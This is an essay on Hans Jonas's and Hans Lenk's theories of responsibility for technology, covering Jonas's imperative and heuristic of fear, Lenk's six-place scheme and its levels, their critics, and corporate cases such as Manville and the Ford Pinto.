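# Hans Lenk and Hans Jonas on Responsibility for Technology, and the Critics of Lenk's Theory

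## What Jonas and Lenk mean by responsibility

In everyday use, being responsible means having to answer for something. The German word for responsibility, *Verantwortung*, originally meant answering, probably answering an accusation. In the 1970s and 1980s, the German philosophers Hans Jonas and Hans Lenk asked what responsibility requires of people who own nuclear weapons, spray pesticides and alter genes, and whose actions can have effects long after everyone involved is dead.

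Jonas (1903–1993) studied under Martin Heidegger, left Nazi Germany for Palestine and later taught at the New School for Social Research in New York. He set out his ethics of technology in a Los Angeles lecture, *Technology and Responsibility* (1972), and expanded it into the book *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* (1979), published in English in 1984. The German environmental movement adopted the book as a reference work but read it selectively, as Theis (2019) notes in *Hans Jonas' Ethik der Verantwortung*.

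Lenk was born in Berlin in 1935 and died in Karlsruhe on 30 July 2024, according to the KrimDok library record *Lenk, Hans 1935-2024*. He won Olympic gold with the German rowing eight in 1960 and was professor of philosophy at Karlsruhe from 1969 to 2003. Armin Grunwald, who heads the institute for technology assessment in Karlsruhe, counted him among the pioneers of technology ethics in Germany in the obituary *On the death of Hans Lenk*. Lenk responded early to Jonas's book, in the 1981 lecture *Herausforderung der Ethik durch technologische Macht* ("The challenge to ethics from technological power"). He developed his classification of responsibility over the following two decades, largely with the philosopher Matthias Maring. The main books are *Technik und Ethik* (1987), which Lenk edited with Günter Ropohl, *Zwischen Wissenschaft und Ethik* (1992) and *Konkrete Humanität* (1998).

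### Jonas's new imperative

Jonas begins with older moral codes, which could take for granted that human beings did nature no lasting harm. He cites the chorus in Sophocles' *Antigone*, which marvels that man wears away the earth with his plough year after year, yet the earth does not tire. Because people could not do nature lasting harm, Jonas argues, their treatment of it raised no moral question. Morality governed dealings between people who lived at the same time and mostly near one another. It judged an act by its intention and its close effects. If a well-meant, well-considered act led to harm decades later, people attributed the harm to chance or providence and did not blame the agent.

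Modern technology upsets this arrangement. Its effects spread across the planet, and some are irreversible. They also accumulate, so each generation acts under conditions that earlier acts have changed, and past experience becomes a poor guide. Many people contribute to one outcome, so the doer, the deed and the effect are no longer linked as they are when one neighbour cheats another. The power to act also grows faster than the ability to predict. Jonas concludes that humans are now responsible for the whole biosphere, because they can ruin it. He also holds that they have a duty to know the consequences of their actions and to admit what they don't know. The old rules of justice and honesty still hold for daily life, but they don't cover effects on this scale.

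Jonas therefore proposes a new imperative, which he words in four ways. People should act so that the effects of their action "are compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". More simply, they should not endanger the conditions under which humanity can go on indefinitely. He contrasts this with Immanuel Kant's test for an action, which was whether the agent could will its principle as a universal law without contradiction. Jonas objects that a generation could, without contradicting itself, pursue its own happiness even if that meant later generations would never exist. The duty to ensure that humanity continues must therefore have another basis.

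Jonas addresses the imperative to public policy rather than private conduct, since only collective action has effects on this scale. The word "genuine" matters because bare survival would not satisfy him. He worries about mass behaviour control and genetic redesign as well as extinction. It is harder to say what would satisfy him. Theis finds that formulas such as "the true human being" give only an outline, perhaps with the biblical image of man behind it. The imperative is clearest about catastrophes and gets vaguer as the cases become less extreme.

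Jonas gives a metaphysical argument for why there should be human beings at all. He reasons that living things pursue purposes and that a world with purposes is better than one without, so whoever is able to protect what exists has an obligation to do so. Philosophers have long objected to arguments that derive an "ought" from an "is", and Theis judges the step from purpose to value unclear. Jonas conceded in a footnote that he was relying on a spontaneous preference for one of two logically possible options. Many readers may have skipped this argument. Chernilo (2017), in the chapter *Responsibility*, reports Jonas's half-hearted complaint that the book owed its success more to circumstances, such as the rise of Green politics, than to its ontology.

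### Two concepts of responsibility

The imperative concerns the future, whereas the usual concept of responsibility concerns damage already done. Somebody causes the damage, others demand an account, and the culprit faces some consequence. Jonas calls this concept formal because it sets no aims and amounts to the rule that anyone who acts may have to answer for the act. In a passage that Lenk quotes, Jonas describes it as a precondition of morality but not yet morality itself.

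Jonas's second concept concerns what is still to be done. A person is responsible *for* someone or something whose fate lies in that person's power. In the key sentence among the extracts in the University of Vienna's *Hans Jonas*, he writes that control over another's welfare includes an obligation for it. Anyone who uses the power while ignoring the obligation acts irresponsibly, even if nobody has suffered damage yet. This is the main difference from the first concept, under which people answer only for what they have already done.

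Jonas's model case is the responsibility of parents for their child. The child's existence is enough to make them responsible, without any agreement. Jonas points to the newborn "whose mere breathing" addresses a demand to the world around it. In Theis's reconstruction, parental responsibility covers the child's whole being, allows no time off, and aims at a future in which the child can take on responsibility in turn. It is also not reciprocal, because the infant can do nothing for the parents in return.

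The statesman is the second case, and differs from the parent in most outward respects. A politician chooses the task, seeks power to carry it out, works through institutions, and looks after a community of mostly strangers. Jonas nevertheless finds the same wholeness, continuity and concern with the future in both roles. Parents may let go once a child grows up, but Jonas holds, against Marxist views of history, that a society has no adulthood towards which it is developing. He can therefore tell the statesman only to do nothing that would prevent others like him from appearing, so that responsible action remains possible later.

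Theis calls this political part very general, to the point of triviality. That seems fair, and the problem comes from using the parent as the model. The newborn is a strong example of how power over the helpless creates an obligation, but in that case everyone knows which child needs care and who its parents are. With a polluted river or a warming atmosphere, people dispute who is responsible.

### The heuristic of fear

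Jonas thinks we have a duty to the distant future even though nobody knows what a technology will have done in two hundred years. He treats this uncertainty as grounds for a rule that the bad forecast counts for more than the good one when the stakes are ultimate. The rule builds on his heuristic of fear, the idea that people learn what they value in human life by picturing its loss. Jonas therefore asks for well-informed thought experiments about what could go wrong.

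In 1972 Jonas still doubted that fear was enough. He thought it works for dangers close enough to hit us but that remote ones don't move people, and he wondered whether an ethics could manage without some sense of the sacred. By 1979 he had made fear a duty. He meant a reasoned fear for something vulnerable, joined to the hope of averting the harm, and he distinguished it from timidity. This partly answers his earlier doubt, because people can have a duty to cultivate a concern they don't feel spontaneously.

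The rule forbids gambles with "the existence or essence of man as a whole", as quoted in English in the Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*. It is not a general instruction to assume the worst. Jonas permits staking everything to ward off the greatest evil, but not to achieve the greatest good. He puts the great ventures of technology in the second class because he thinks people undertake them to improve a tolerable condition, not to escape an intolerable one. Real projects may not divide so neatly, since a new energy source could be an improvement for one country and a rescue for another.

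### Lenk's scheme and its levels

Lenk took over the forward-looking concept under the name of custodial responsibility (*Hegerverantwortung*, after the German word for a gamekeeper), while insisting that it joins the older concept and does not replace it. His own theory starts somewhere drier, with the logical form of the word "responsible". The encyclopedia entry *Responsibility*, which presents the German tradition that Lenk and Maring set out to synthesise, analyses it as a relation with up to six places. The entry's example is a driver at a traffic light:

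- someone (the driver)
- is responsible for something (stopping at the light)
- to an addressee (other motorists and pedestrians)
- before a judging body (the police or the courts)
- by a standard (the traffic laws)
- within a domain (driving a car).

The Polish logician I. M. Bocheński had earlier used only two or three places. The additional ones help identify what people disagree about. A chemical firm might readily accept that it must answer to its shareholders for a spill but deny that it must answer to the town downstream. The firm and the town then agree about the act but disagree about the addressee. Places can also coincide, as when an employer is both the person to whom an engineer owes good work and the one who judges it. By itself, the scheme shows where a claim about responsibility is incomplete but not who ought to fill the missing place.

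Lenk distinguishes levels of responsibility. The basic case is action responsibility, in which people answer for what their own acts or omissions bring about. When they act jointly, each has co-responsibility, and an organisation as such can have corporate responsibility. Role responsibility comes with a job, office or task, whether a contract or custom defines the duties. Much of it has little to do with morality. Arriving punctually for an appointment, for example, mostly helps an organisation run smoothly.

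Universal moral responsibility arises when an action affects the well-being of other people or living beings. It applies to anyone in a similar situation, and nobody can delegate it. Sharing it among many people doesn't reduce it for any of them. This last claim is much less obvious than the rest of the scheme.

The entry treats legal responsibility as a variety of role responsibility, whereas Lenk's 1996 version gives it a level of its own. The separation makes some sense, because law has its own judges and its own tests of fault, such as intent and negligence, and in some areas it imposes liability without fault.

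The levels are analytical distinctions, similar to the sociologist Max Weber's ideal types, and they overlap in real cases. The word "levels" is therefore slightly unfortunate, since it suggests that they are separate. The overlap also makes it less important that the entry first counts three levels and later puts role and universal moral responsibility together on a second one. Action responsibility is the basic form, in which someone answers for some outcome. Role, law and morality each specify to whom the person answers, who judges them and by what standard, and they often do so for the same act.

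### One engineer and one dam

*Responsibility* includes the example of an engineer who designs a dam. Suppose she has signed off the calculation for the spillway, the channel that lets floodwater past the dam.

Her action responsibility covers the design, including its technical correctness, safety, cost and feasibility. If the dam breaks, the first step is to establish how, if at all, her work contributed. The possible causes listed in the entry include honest mistakes in the structural analysis, negligence, incompetence, crime and substandard materials. She would not have caused all of these herself. If the contractor poured bad concrete, for example, that was not her doing, although she may have omitted a test she should have made.

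Because of her role, she also answers to her client and employer, who expect a design that meets the specification within the budget, and to her profession, whose codes of ethics commonly put public safety first. A court would judge her by the rules in force and by whether she took due care. These judgments can differ, so she might satisfy a court and still have failed her client.

She also has a universal moral responsibility to the people who live below the dam. This responsibility does not depend on any contract, and she cannot transfer it to her supervisor by citing an instruction. If the client asks for a smaller and cheaper spillway, her role responsibility and her moral responsibility conflict when she decides whether to sign. Lenk and Maring drew up their priority rules for conflicts of this kind.

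Jonas's concept is most distinctive when nothing goes wrong. Even if a dam stands for a century, the client is satisfied and no one is hurt, Jonas holds that those with the power to dam the river had a duty from the first sketch on, because the river, the valley and the people who would live there later depended on them. The entry classes his idea under universal moral responsibility, which extends to living beings, so the concept adds no fifth level but changes why the duty exists and when it begins.

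In his 1981 lecture, Lenk takes from the philosopher Robert Spaemann the case of a dam in Tennessee. An American court barred the dam from operating because it would have wiped out a small species of fish that lived nowhere else. The court's objection had nothing to do with whether the dam was structurally sound. Lenk thought that a species obviously has a stronger claim to survive than individual animals do, but he admitted that ethics was somewhat at a loss to explain why.

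Jonas at least gives a reason to care for other living things. In the University of Vienna extracts, he says that the abundance of life that nature brought forth, and that is now at our mercy, has a claim to our care for its own sake. But he also holds that nature must give way to the higher dignity of man where the two conflict, so his view doesn't clearly settle whether to protect a fish or build a dam that would supply a town with electricity. The heuristic of fear doesn't help either, because one dam does not put humanity at stake.

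Jonas's duty also looks incomplete in Lenk's six places. It has an object, the valley and whatever lives in it. The "someone" is uncertain, because the engineer holds only a small part of the power and Jonas was addressing public policy. Some of those to whom she would owe an answer are not yet born, and no judging body hears them. Jonas himself recognized this last difficulty, noting that the unborn have no lobby and that the culprits will be gone by the time they can complain. Lenk suggested giving them a voice through a federal commissioner who would look after their interests.

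## What Lenk accepted and rejected in Jonas's book

Lenk proposed his commissioner for future generations in the Bitburg lecture of 1981, two years after Jonas's book appeared. About eight pages of the lecture deal with the book. Lenk agrees with most of it, and his objections mainly concern how new Jonas's ethics is and how far it reaches.

### What Lenk took over

Lenk accepts that technology has become too powerful for an ethics made for dealings between neighbours, and he concludes that power and knowledge create obligations. His main reason is the way modern damage arises. Several factories may each emit a pollutant in an amount too small to hurt anyone, while the mixture makes people ill. No one can then identify a culprit, so the rule that the polluter pays cannot be applied. Lenk thinks it would be irresponsible to let such a process continue unchecked merely because nobody can assign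 the blame.

A forward-looking duty fills this gap and makes omissions easier to judge. Lenk asks his audience to imagine a strike by the chemists and engineers who monitor the water supply. They would poison nobody, but people could still hold them accountable for what followed, because their position lets them prevent harm. He extends the duty to animal species, ecosystems and future generations.

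Lenk also notices that Jonas reverses Kant's principle that people can do whatever they ought to do. Jonas starts from what people can do and derives a duty to control that power. The physicist Edward Teller, who led work on the hydrogen bomb, had reversed the principle differently when he told an interviewer in 1975 that people should apply whatever they understand. Lenk rejects Teller's version and adds that it doesn't even describe industry accurately, since companies put only about one patent in twenty into production.

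### Schweitzer and the claim to novelty

Jonas begins the printed version of his 1972 lecture by claiming that "all previous ethics" took the human condition as given once for all. In the book he adds that no earlier ethics outside religion had prepared people to see the biosphere as something they hold in trust. Lenk calls this false. Albert Schweitzer, the theologian and doctor, had already taught reverence for all life. Lenk also quotes the political scientist Victor Ferkiss, who in 1969 cited Schweitzer's view that a morality confined to dealings between humans is half a morality. Other forerunners included the American conservationist Aldo Leopold, who set out a "land ethic" in *A Sand County Almanac* (1949).

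Jonas could answer that Schweitzer falls under his exception for religion, though Schweitzer offered reverence for life as something any thinking person could reach. A better defence is that Schweitzer mainly tells individuals how to treat the creatures they encounter, and says much less about millions of people who jointly alter a river over fifty years. The objection therefore succeeds against Jonas's claim about who and what counts morally, but does little to weaken his claim about collective action and time.

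### Would Kant have agreed?

Lenk's most ambitious objection concerns Kant. Jonas had called Kant's imperative merely formal and addressed to individuals, and he wanted one with content. *Das Prinzip Verantwortung von Hans Jonas* (Schmidt 2017) still draws this contrast. Lenk grants that Kant addresses individuals but points out that Jonas's own wording, "act so that", does the same. He also cites Kant's formula that you should treat humanity, in your own person and in everyone else's, always also as an end and never merely as a means. Kant calls this the supreme limiting condition on everyone's freedom of action. Lenk thinks it extends easily to collective agents, the distant future and the existence of humanity as such. He says Kant could equally have endorsed Jonas's statement that humanity has no right to commit suicide. Lenk concludes that Jonas adds nothing new about duty itself.

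The extension works for part of what Jonas wants. Suppose a government buries nuclear waste in containers that will leak in three hundred years. If people live nearby then, the government has used them as a means to cheap electricity. Kant's principle applies in much the same way even though these people are not yet born and thousands of officials and engineers took part.

It is harder to derive a duty to ensure that there are people at all. If everyone now alive freely decided to have no children, they would coerce nobody, and there would be no later person for them to treat as a mere means. A limiting condition restricts what people may do to persons, and here they would be doing nothing to anyone. Jonas's original complaint, that a generation could consistently choose its own happiness even if that meant having no successors, therefore applies to this formula as well.

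Lenk's best reply would probably use the phrase "in your own person". Kant used it to condemn suicide, and one could argue that a species that lets itself die out commits suicide collectively, but the childless generation kills nobody. The reply also relies on two meanings of *Menschheit*, "humanity". In Kant's formula it mostly means the rational nature in each person, whereas Jonas is talking about the species. To connect the two, Lenk needs a further premise, for example that rational nature is so valuable that people must keep it in existence. That premise is very close to the metaphysics for which critics attack Jonas. *Responsibility to Nature?* argues similarly, combining Jonas's ontology of man with an ontological reading of Kant's imperative to derive a responsibility for coming generations and the biosphere.

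So Lenk seems right that duties *towards* future people need no new imperative, but wrong that a duty to *have* successors follows so easily from Kant. He partly concedes this when he says that one can modify Kant's formulas without distorting their meaning, because if the formulas need modifying, Jonas has added something.

### Two responsibilities at once

Lenk sums up Jonas's main idea as a transition from the responsibility of someone who caused harm to that of a trustee. He then withdraws the word "transition" because people are still responsible for what they have done, although side effects now make this responsibility harder to bear and to assign.

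The correction clarifies Jonas's view more than it refutes it, since Jonas himself had called the older concept a precondition of morality. It still matters in practice, because a firm that has spilled solvent into a river can't meet its responsibility for the spill by paying for a nature reserve, and a firm with a clean record still has to look after the river.

Lenk disagrees more directly about what people can be responsible for. Jonas holds that only living things can be objects of responsibility, because they are needy and under threat. Lenk finds this hard to understand, since Jonas starts from the idea that power over something creates a duty toward it. By that reasoning, people who can blast away a mountainside should be responsible for it. Lenk asks whether they should preserve a landscape or an ecosystem only because of the life in it.

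Jonas has an answer to this fair question. In his account, responsibility depends both on a person's power over something and on that thing's own claim on the person. A newborn has needs that others can fail to meet, but it isn't obvious what a bare rock face needs. Lenk leaves open whether lifeless nature can be an end in itself, so he adds lifeless things to the objects of responsibility without explaining where their claim comes from. He could say that people are responsible *for* a landscape but owe this *to* other people, including future people who would want to see it. That would justify protecting many landscapes, but it would bring back the human-centred view he wanted to supplement.

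### Risk and politics

Jonas gives priority to the bad forecast when the stakes are ultimate, whereas Lenk weighs a technology's expected benefits against its expected harms. Lenk defends this weighing in a long footnote against Spaemann, who wanted an unconditional ban instead and thought that the state must keep nuclear power stations from operating. Lenk replies that such a strict standard would also have ruled out motor traffic, which kills pedestrians and children every year and would cost even more to undo than nuclear power. He also thinks that a generation that refuses nuclear power may leave its successors short of energy. He admits that he isn't competent to do the weighing in detail, and his claim that engineers can dismantle old reactors assumes that someone will solve the problem of storing nuclear waste.

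The footnote does not refute Jonas, because his rule covers only gambles with humanity as a whole. Lenk even sets a limit much like Jonas's. The weighing must include the rights and foreseeable interests of later generations, and nobody may endanger their existence in human dignity. Lenk (1997) tightened this further in *Progress, Values, and Responsibility* by ranking inalienable rights above avoiding harm, and avoiding harm above benefit. He still usually ranked direct responsibility above responsibility for remote consequences, except when those consequences are especially serious or long-lasting.

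Lenk and Jonas still disagree about uncertainty. If two competent forecasts differ on whether a technology endangers humanity, Jonas tells people to act on the worse one. Lenk says in the lecture that doubtful cases should be decided in favour of those affected. In his nuclear example, however, future people stand to lose either way, from the waste or from the shortage, so this advice doesn't show which option to choose. He can insist that someone must weigh the risks, but the experts disagree about how much weight to give each one.

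Jonas thinks that only a very high degree of politically imposed discipline can put the future ahead of present advantage. Lenk reports this without comment and proposes something milder: procedures for debate and voting in which advocates speak for people who can't take part, under guidelines that later majorities can revise. He spreads the duty of prevention over experts, teams, a whole generation, and society and its representatives, and he doubts that a single commission could steer research. He also holds that humanity cannot halt technical progress, because it now depends on it and could not free itself without catastrophes. He directs this remark at the philosopher Herbert Marcuse. Jonas made the weaker demand that progress be reined in.

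Lenk also thought that later generations might one day acquire a right that courts could enforce. Something close to this happened in April 2021, when Germany's Federal Constitutional Court declared the country's 2019 climate law partly unconstitutional. In *Das „Prinzip Antworten“*, Hoppe (2024) quotes the court's reasoning that the constitution requires the state, under certain conditions, to distribute opportunities for freedom proportionately across generations. The ruling binds a parliament more firmly than a commissioner could, and it did not require the political discipline that Jonas thought unavoidable.

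### The remark on global heating

We can test these attitudes to risk against later knowledge in one passage of the lecture. Jonas had welcomed nuclear fusion as an energy source but warned that its heat might warm the planet. Lenk describes this as the danger of a greenhouse effect, with a changing climate and melting polar ice, and replies that Jonas considerably overdramatises it for the time being. He says that anyone who has flown over the vast Arctic ice and visited the Amazon forests can only regard the worry about the heat humans produce as a Eurocentric exaggeration.

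The passage mixes up waste heat and the greenhouse effect. Machines, power stations and bodies give off waste heat, which escapes into space fairly quickly. In the greenhouse effect, gases such as carbon dioxide slow the escape of heat that comes mainly from the sun, for as long as they stay in the air. A fusion reactor would produce waste heat but would not emit carbon dioxide while running.

Lenk was right about waste heat. It matters locally, for example in cities, but its effect on the whole planet is very small compared with the warming from greenhouse gases. Jonas even counted the body heat of billions of people and their animals, which adds practically nothing to the total because it comes from food, and so from sunlight that plants captured shortly before. Fusion heat has not become a problem either, since *Zur Verantwortung von Natur* still describes fusion as experimental some forty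 years later.

If the remark also covers the greenhouse effect, as Lenk's wording suggests, it was badly wrong. Greenhouse gas emissions have warmed the planet and Arctic sea ice has shrunk, and the size of the ice was never evidence that it would last. Lenk's position was slightly less careless than this passage, because he lists climate change among possible irreversible damage earlier in the same lecture and calls for saving energy right after the remark. By 1997 he was writing, without mentioning his earlier remark, that "everyone has heard about the CO2 problem" and that a self-destroying dynamic might already be under way.

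The case favours Jonas on the whole. Someone who followed his rule in 1981 would have taken the greenhouse forecast seriously before the evidence was overwhelming, whereas Lenk relied on an impression from an aeroplane. But that person would also have feared the heat from fusion, and so hesitated over a source of energy that could replace coal. Although Jonas asked for well-informed thought experiments, his own was not well informed on this point. People who use the heuristic of fear need good physics to judge which bad forecasts deserve attention.

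### Does more power mean more responsibility?

Jonas and Lenk share the premise that responsibility grows with power. In 1997 Lenk wrote that humankind's responsibilities had grown, "if not exploded", in proportion to its technology. In *Prometheus’ Legacy*, Klenk and Sand (2020) attack this premise, which they call the Olympian view, after the gods who punished Prometheus for giving people fire. They attribute it to Jonas and to the philosophers Carl Mitcham, Kurt Bayertz and Peter-Paul Verbeek. They do not name Lenk, but their objections affect him too because he holds the same premise.

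One of their objections is that sentences about what "humankind" can now do hide differences in who has the power. Air travel, for example, has widened what some people can do, while others cannot afford to fly. Those whose mobility has not increased are not responsible for repairing the damage that flying does to the environment. The criticism is a good one, and it applies to Lenk's sentence as much as to anything in Jonas. Lenk can answer it better than Jonas, because he also says that individuals share joint responsibility according to their degree of influence.

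Klenk and Sand's main argument is a reduction to absurdity. Every new technology brings new responsibilities, and people meet these with further technologies, which bring more, but human capacities are limited. They compare humanity to a woman who promises one group of friends after another to meet them on the same Saturday evening. At some point she has to stop promising, because she has a duty not to take on more duties than she can fulfil. By the same reasoning, humanity would have to stop developing technology, which Klenk and Sand consider absurd.

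The argument rests on the assumption that stopping is the safe choice, which Lenk had already denied with his point about catastrophes. If people depend on vaccines, fertiliser and electricity, then whoever halts development also exercises power over them and has to answer for the result. The comparison with the promises fails here because nobody suffers when the woman declines a further invitation. The comparison also puts the whole burden on one person, while Lenk divides it among many, which raises the separate problem of whether he can still say who has to do what.

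Klenk and Sand want to reverse the order. In their "Promethean" view, people first have a duty to relieve hunger or disease, and should then ask whether a technology is the right means. This advice is sensible, but it differs less from Jonas's view than they suggest. They describe the Olympians as preoccupied with blame and offer forward-looking responsibility as the remedy, but Jonas had already made that the centre of his book, and Lenk had adopted it.

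In 1980 the philosopher Hermann Lübbe had raised a different doubt, which Lenk discusses in the lecture. Lübbe accepted the link between power and responsibility, and held that nobody's responsibility extends further than their power to act. He thought scientists lack this power over side effects they neither intend nor foresee, so they cannot be responsible for them. Lenk takes a middle position, holding that researchers do not answer for every later use of a discovery but have a duty to prevent harm wherever they can estimate and avert it.

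### Recent defences of Jonas

Some recent writers have defended Jonas where Lenk's approach looks vulnerable. The sociologist Hoppe complains that debates about the ecological crisis reduce responsibility to attribution, or establishing who is to blame. Writers then blame individual consumers, the "Global North" or humanity in general. On this understanding, people can determine responsibility only afterwards, and a company can accept it in an advertising campaign without changing anything. Hoppe values Jonas because he starts from the thing that needs care rather than from the culprit.

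Hoppe's defence is qualified. She finds Jonas paternalistic towards nature and too confident that people can calculate the future. She also thinks that fear of a coming apocalypse paralyses people and leaves out the regions where people have already lost the basis of their lives. She would replace this fear with a continuing practice of responding to particular places and creatures. That may motivate people better, but it helps even less than Jonas's approach when two responses conflict.

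Her criticism applies only partly to Lenk. His six-place scheme is a tool for attribution, but he added custodial responsibility because attribution fails when damage accumulates. Debatin (2016), in *Verantwortung*, shows that the two approaches can work together. Following Lenk's theory of action, he treats responsibility as something people ascribe to an agent, not a property of the act. In a newspaper office, for example, a journalist writes the story, an editorial conference decides on it and somebody else is legally responsible for it. Debatin uses Lenk's co-responsibility to keep them from shifting responsibility onto one another. He draws on Jonas for the unforeseeable effects of innovations and for the feeling that moves people to accept responsibility at all.

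Schmidt defends the foundations of Jonas's theory, which Lenk mostly did not address. Critics charge that Jonas derives an "ought" from an "is". Schmidt replies that the strict separation of facts and values rests on a decision about values. Even if he is right, this only answers the general objection to such arguments. Jonas would still have to show that his own step from purposes in nature to human duties succeeds.

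Neither Hoppe nor Schmidt mentions Lenk, so their defences don't answer his objections about Kant, Schweitzer and landscapes. Jonas lived for twelve years after the Bitburg lecture, but it is unclear whether he ever replied to Lenk. In his 1997 article, Lenk credits Jonas with the point that engineers and scientists share responsibility for preventing catastrophes, but he mentions no reply from him.

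## Corporate cases and the objection that co-responsibility is vague

Lenk spreads the duty to prevent harm over experts, companies and whole generations, so he has to say what each of them must do. Lenk and Maring (1996), in *Technikbewertung*, describe two problems that make this hard in modern industry. One, which they call dilution, arises because hundreds or thousands of people work on a large project, each on a small piece that is hard to trace in the finished result. As more people take part, each person's responsibility seems to shrink until none is left.

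The other problem is cumulation, which Lenk had already raised in 1981 with his example of uncoordinated factories whose emissions do harm only in combination. Suppose fifty factories each release three units of a pollutant into a valley where trees start to die at a hundred units. If one factory closed, 147 units would remain and the trees would still die, so each owner can truthfully say that closing their factory would not have saved the forest. The owners may also be in what Lenk and Maring call a social trap, in which individuals profit from breaking a rule that most others keep, but everyone loses if everyone breaks it.

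Lenk (1998) illustrates this in *Distributability Problems and Challenges to the Future Resolution of Responsibility Conflicts* with a story about a village of wine-growers who want to thank their vicar. Each agrees to pour two litres of his best wine into a barrel. When they open it at the celebration, it contains only water. Presumably each grower thought that nobody would notice two litres of water among so much wine. Lenk asks whether everybody is responsible, or nobody individually, or each to a certain degree. The story is easier to judge than most industrial cases because every grower broke a promise and did wrong whatever the others poured in, whereas the factory owners may have promised nothing and kept within every legal limit.

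### Companies as agents

Lenk and Maring answer the dilution problem by distinguishing two layers of action. When a parliament passes a law, the members' votes are primary actions and passing the law is a secondary action, which can't happen without the votes but isn't identical to any of them. Lenk and Maring think that companies, trade unions, professional associations and the state all act in this secondary way. They accept that such an agent is a kind of social fiction, but its actions have real effects.

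Lenk and Maring argue that a company can be responsible for a secondary action, and that this corporate responsibility is not just the sum of its employees' shares. Co-responsibility, by contrast, always stays with individuals. The two can occur together, so nobody can escape responsibility by pointing to the company. Lenk and Maring also say that corporate responsibility would be empty without the personal responsibility of the people inside the company. Lenk adds that anyone who blames a particular employee has to justify this separately in each case.

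Many philosophers would object that a company has no conscience and feels no guilt. Lenk and Maring reply that it doesn't matter whether companies are persons in a metaphysical sense, because the point of holding them responsible is to influence how they behave. This is a good reason for fines and liability rules but a weaker one for speaking of *moral* responsibility, since a penalty can also change the behaviour of someone who did nothing wrong. Lenk and Maring seem to notice this, because they repeatedly write "moral or analogous to moral".

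The answer also covers only half of the problem. The fifty factories have no common board and make no joint decisions, so there is no organisation to hold responsible. For such cases, Lenk considers legally treating all the relevant polluters in a region as one corporate agent. Victims could then sue any of them for the whole damage, and the polluters would divide the liability among themselves. He also discusses a Japanese rule, introduced after a chemical factory caused the mass mercury poisoning known as Minamata disease, that requires nearby polluters to prove their emissions are harmless. Lenk likes the rule because authorities can apply it, but he objects that being close to the damage doesn't prove that a firm caused it. Both devices help victims get compensation, but they don't settle whether an owner with small, legal emissions has done anything morally wrong.

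### Manville

Lenk and Maring's main example of corporate responsibility is the American asbestos manufacturer Manville. By their account, the firm made asbestos in the 1930s knowing full well that it harmed the workers, who very often developed lung cancer and asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. The firm didn't tell them. It justified continued production by citing the military importance of asbestos and US national security. Lenk and Maring say that the workers had no legal means to defend themselves until after the Second World War. By the time major legal proceedings began, the old board was long gone.

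Lenk and Maring conclude that nobody can hold the new directors personally responsible for what their predecessors did. But they think the firm is still morally responsible to the victims, even where its legal liability is unclear. In such cases they would decide in the victims' favour.

They describe the outcome as a punishment in which the firm had to stay in business and give up all the profit it had made before the settlement proceedings opened, to compensate surviving victims and the descendants of those who had died. They cite no source for this, and "punishment" is misleading. Manville itself filed for bankruptcy protection in 1982 because of the many asbestos lawsuits against it, and its reorganisation set up a trust to pay the victims, partly from company shares and future profits. The correction doesn't much weaken the philosophical argument, since in both versions people who had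 no part in the harm paid for it.

The Manville case shows that an obligation can outlast everyone who brought it about, but it is less clear that the obligation is a moral responsibility of the firm. A company that borrows money and then replaces its board still owes the money, and nobody concludes from this that the company is a moral agent. Someone who rejects corporate moral responsibility could therefore say that Manville owed compensation, that the directors of the 1930s were to blame, and that nothing else needs explaining.

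Lenk and Maring could answer that a debt starts with a contract or a legal rule, whereas on their account Manville owed the workers something before the law recognised it. That seems right, and it's the best argument they can draw from the case. But the workers' claim could also be against the later directors, who controlled the money and knew what had happened. These directors had their own duty to disclose what the firm knew and to pay, even though they didn't inherit any guilt. If they had hidden the old records, they would have been to blame for that themselves.

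Lenk and Maring's Ford Pinto case needs more caution. The Pinto was a small car whose fuel tank could catch fire when another car hit it from behind. Lenk and Maring reproduce a calculation in which Ford estimated that a safety improvement would cost 137 million dollars, or 11 dollars per vehicle, but bring a benefit of only 49.5 million dollars by avoiding 180 deaths by burning, 180 injuries and the loss of 2,100 cars. They call this horrendously inhumane, and also bad business, because Ford had underestimated the number of accidents. However, the calculation covers 11 million cars and 1.5 million trucks, so it can't have been about the Pinto alone. It still illustrates secondary action quite well, because a company can put a price on deaths in general without any employee deciding that a particular person should die.

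### Does sharing make responsibility smaller?

In *Kritik der Verantwortung*, Heidbrink (2003) argues that responsibility becomes vaguer the further people extend it to complex social and historical processes. His criticism is general, ranging from environmental policy to compensation for Nazi crimes. It affects Lenk because he makes two claims about shared responsibility that are hard to combine.

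*Responsibility* claims that moral responsibility does not shrink when many people share it. Lenk holds that responsibility comes in degrees. He calls it a function of power, influence and knowledge, so people near the centre of an organisation have more of it than people at the edge. With Earl MacCormac, a former science adviser of North Carolina, he set out to model this mathematically by treating the organisation as a network. But Lenk also says that moral responsibility doesn't suit percentages, and that one can only say whether one person has more or less of it than another.

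The number of colleagues a person has often affects their position, which makes it hard for Lenk to say that responsibility depends on the position and not on the number. One member can easily change the result on a committee of three, but hardly ever on a committee of three hundred. If responsibility follows influence, each member of the larger committee has less responsibility, which is what Lenk wants to rule out. He admits that "there is still much work to be done" to combine the two ideas.

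An invented example shows where the difficulty lies. A thousand people build and run a storage site for solvents. A weld on one tank fails, and solvent gets into a town's drinking water, causing 50 million euros in damage. Twenty engineers had read a test report showing the weld was weak, and any one of them could have stopped the filling with a phone call. The director had not read the report but had cut the budget for checking such reports. The other 979 laid cables, kept the accounts or cooked in the canteen, and knew nothing about the weld.

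Lenk's claim that sharing doesn't diminish responsibility works well when applied to what each person had to do. Each engineer had a full duty to make the call, even though nineteen others had read the report too. The director had to make sure that somebody acted on warnings. The other 979 had to do their own work properly and report any danger they noticed. Lenk agrees that people with no possible influence aren't responsible, but he also counts anyone who could disturb or destroy the system as co-responsible. That is too broad, since a cook could disturb the site by blocking the gate with a van, and this hardly makes the cook co-responsible for the weld.

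Blame is more difficult. Each engineer is fully to blame for keeping silent, because a call from any one of them would have prevented the accident. This fits Lenk's test, which counts a failure to act as a cause if acting would have prevented the damage. Such blame needn't add up to a hundred per cent. But suppose the company's rules required eleven of the twenty to object before anyone could stop the filling, and nobody objected. No single objection would have changed the outcome, so by Lenk's test no engineer's silence caused the accident, and the dilution problem returns. We can still blame each engineer for not trying, but that is blame for the engineer's own conduct, not for the poisoned water.

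It is also unclear whether the director or an engineer is more to blame, since the director had more power but the engineer had more knowledge. Lenk says that power and knowledge both count but gives no rule for weighing them against each other, so he can't always provide even the comparison that he offers in place of percentages.

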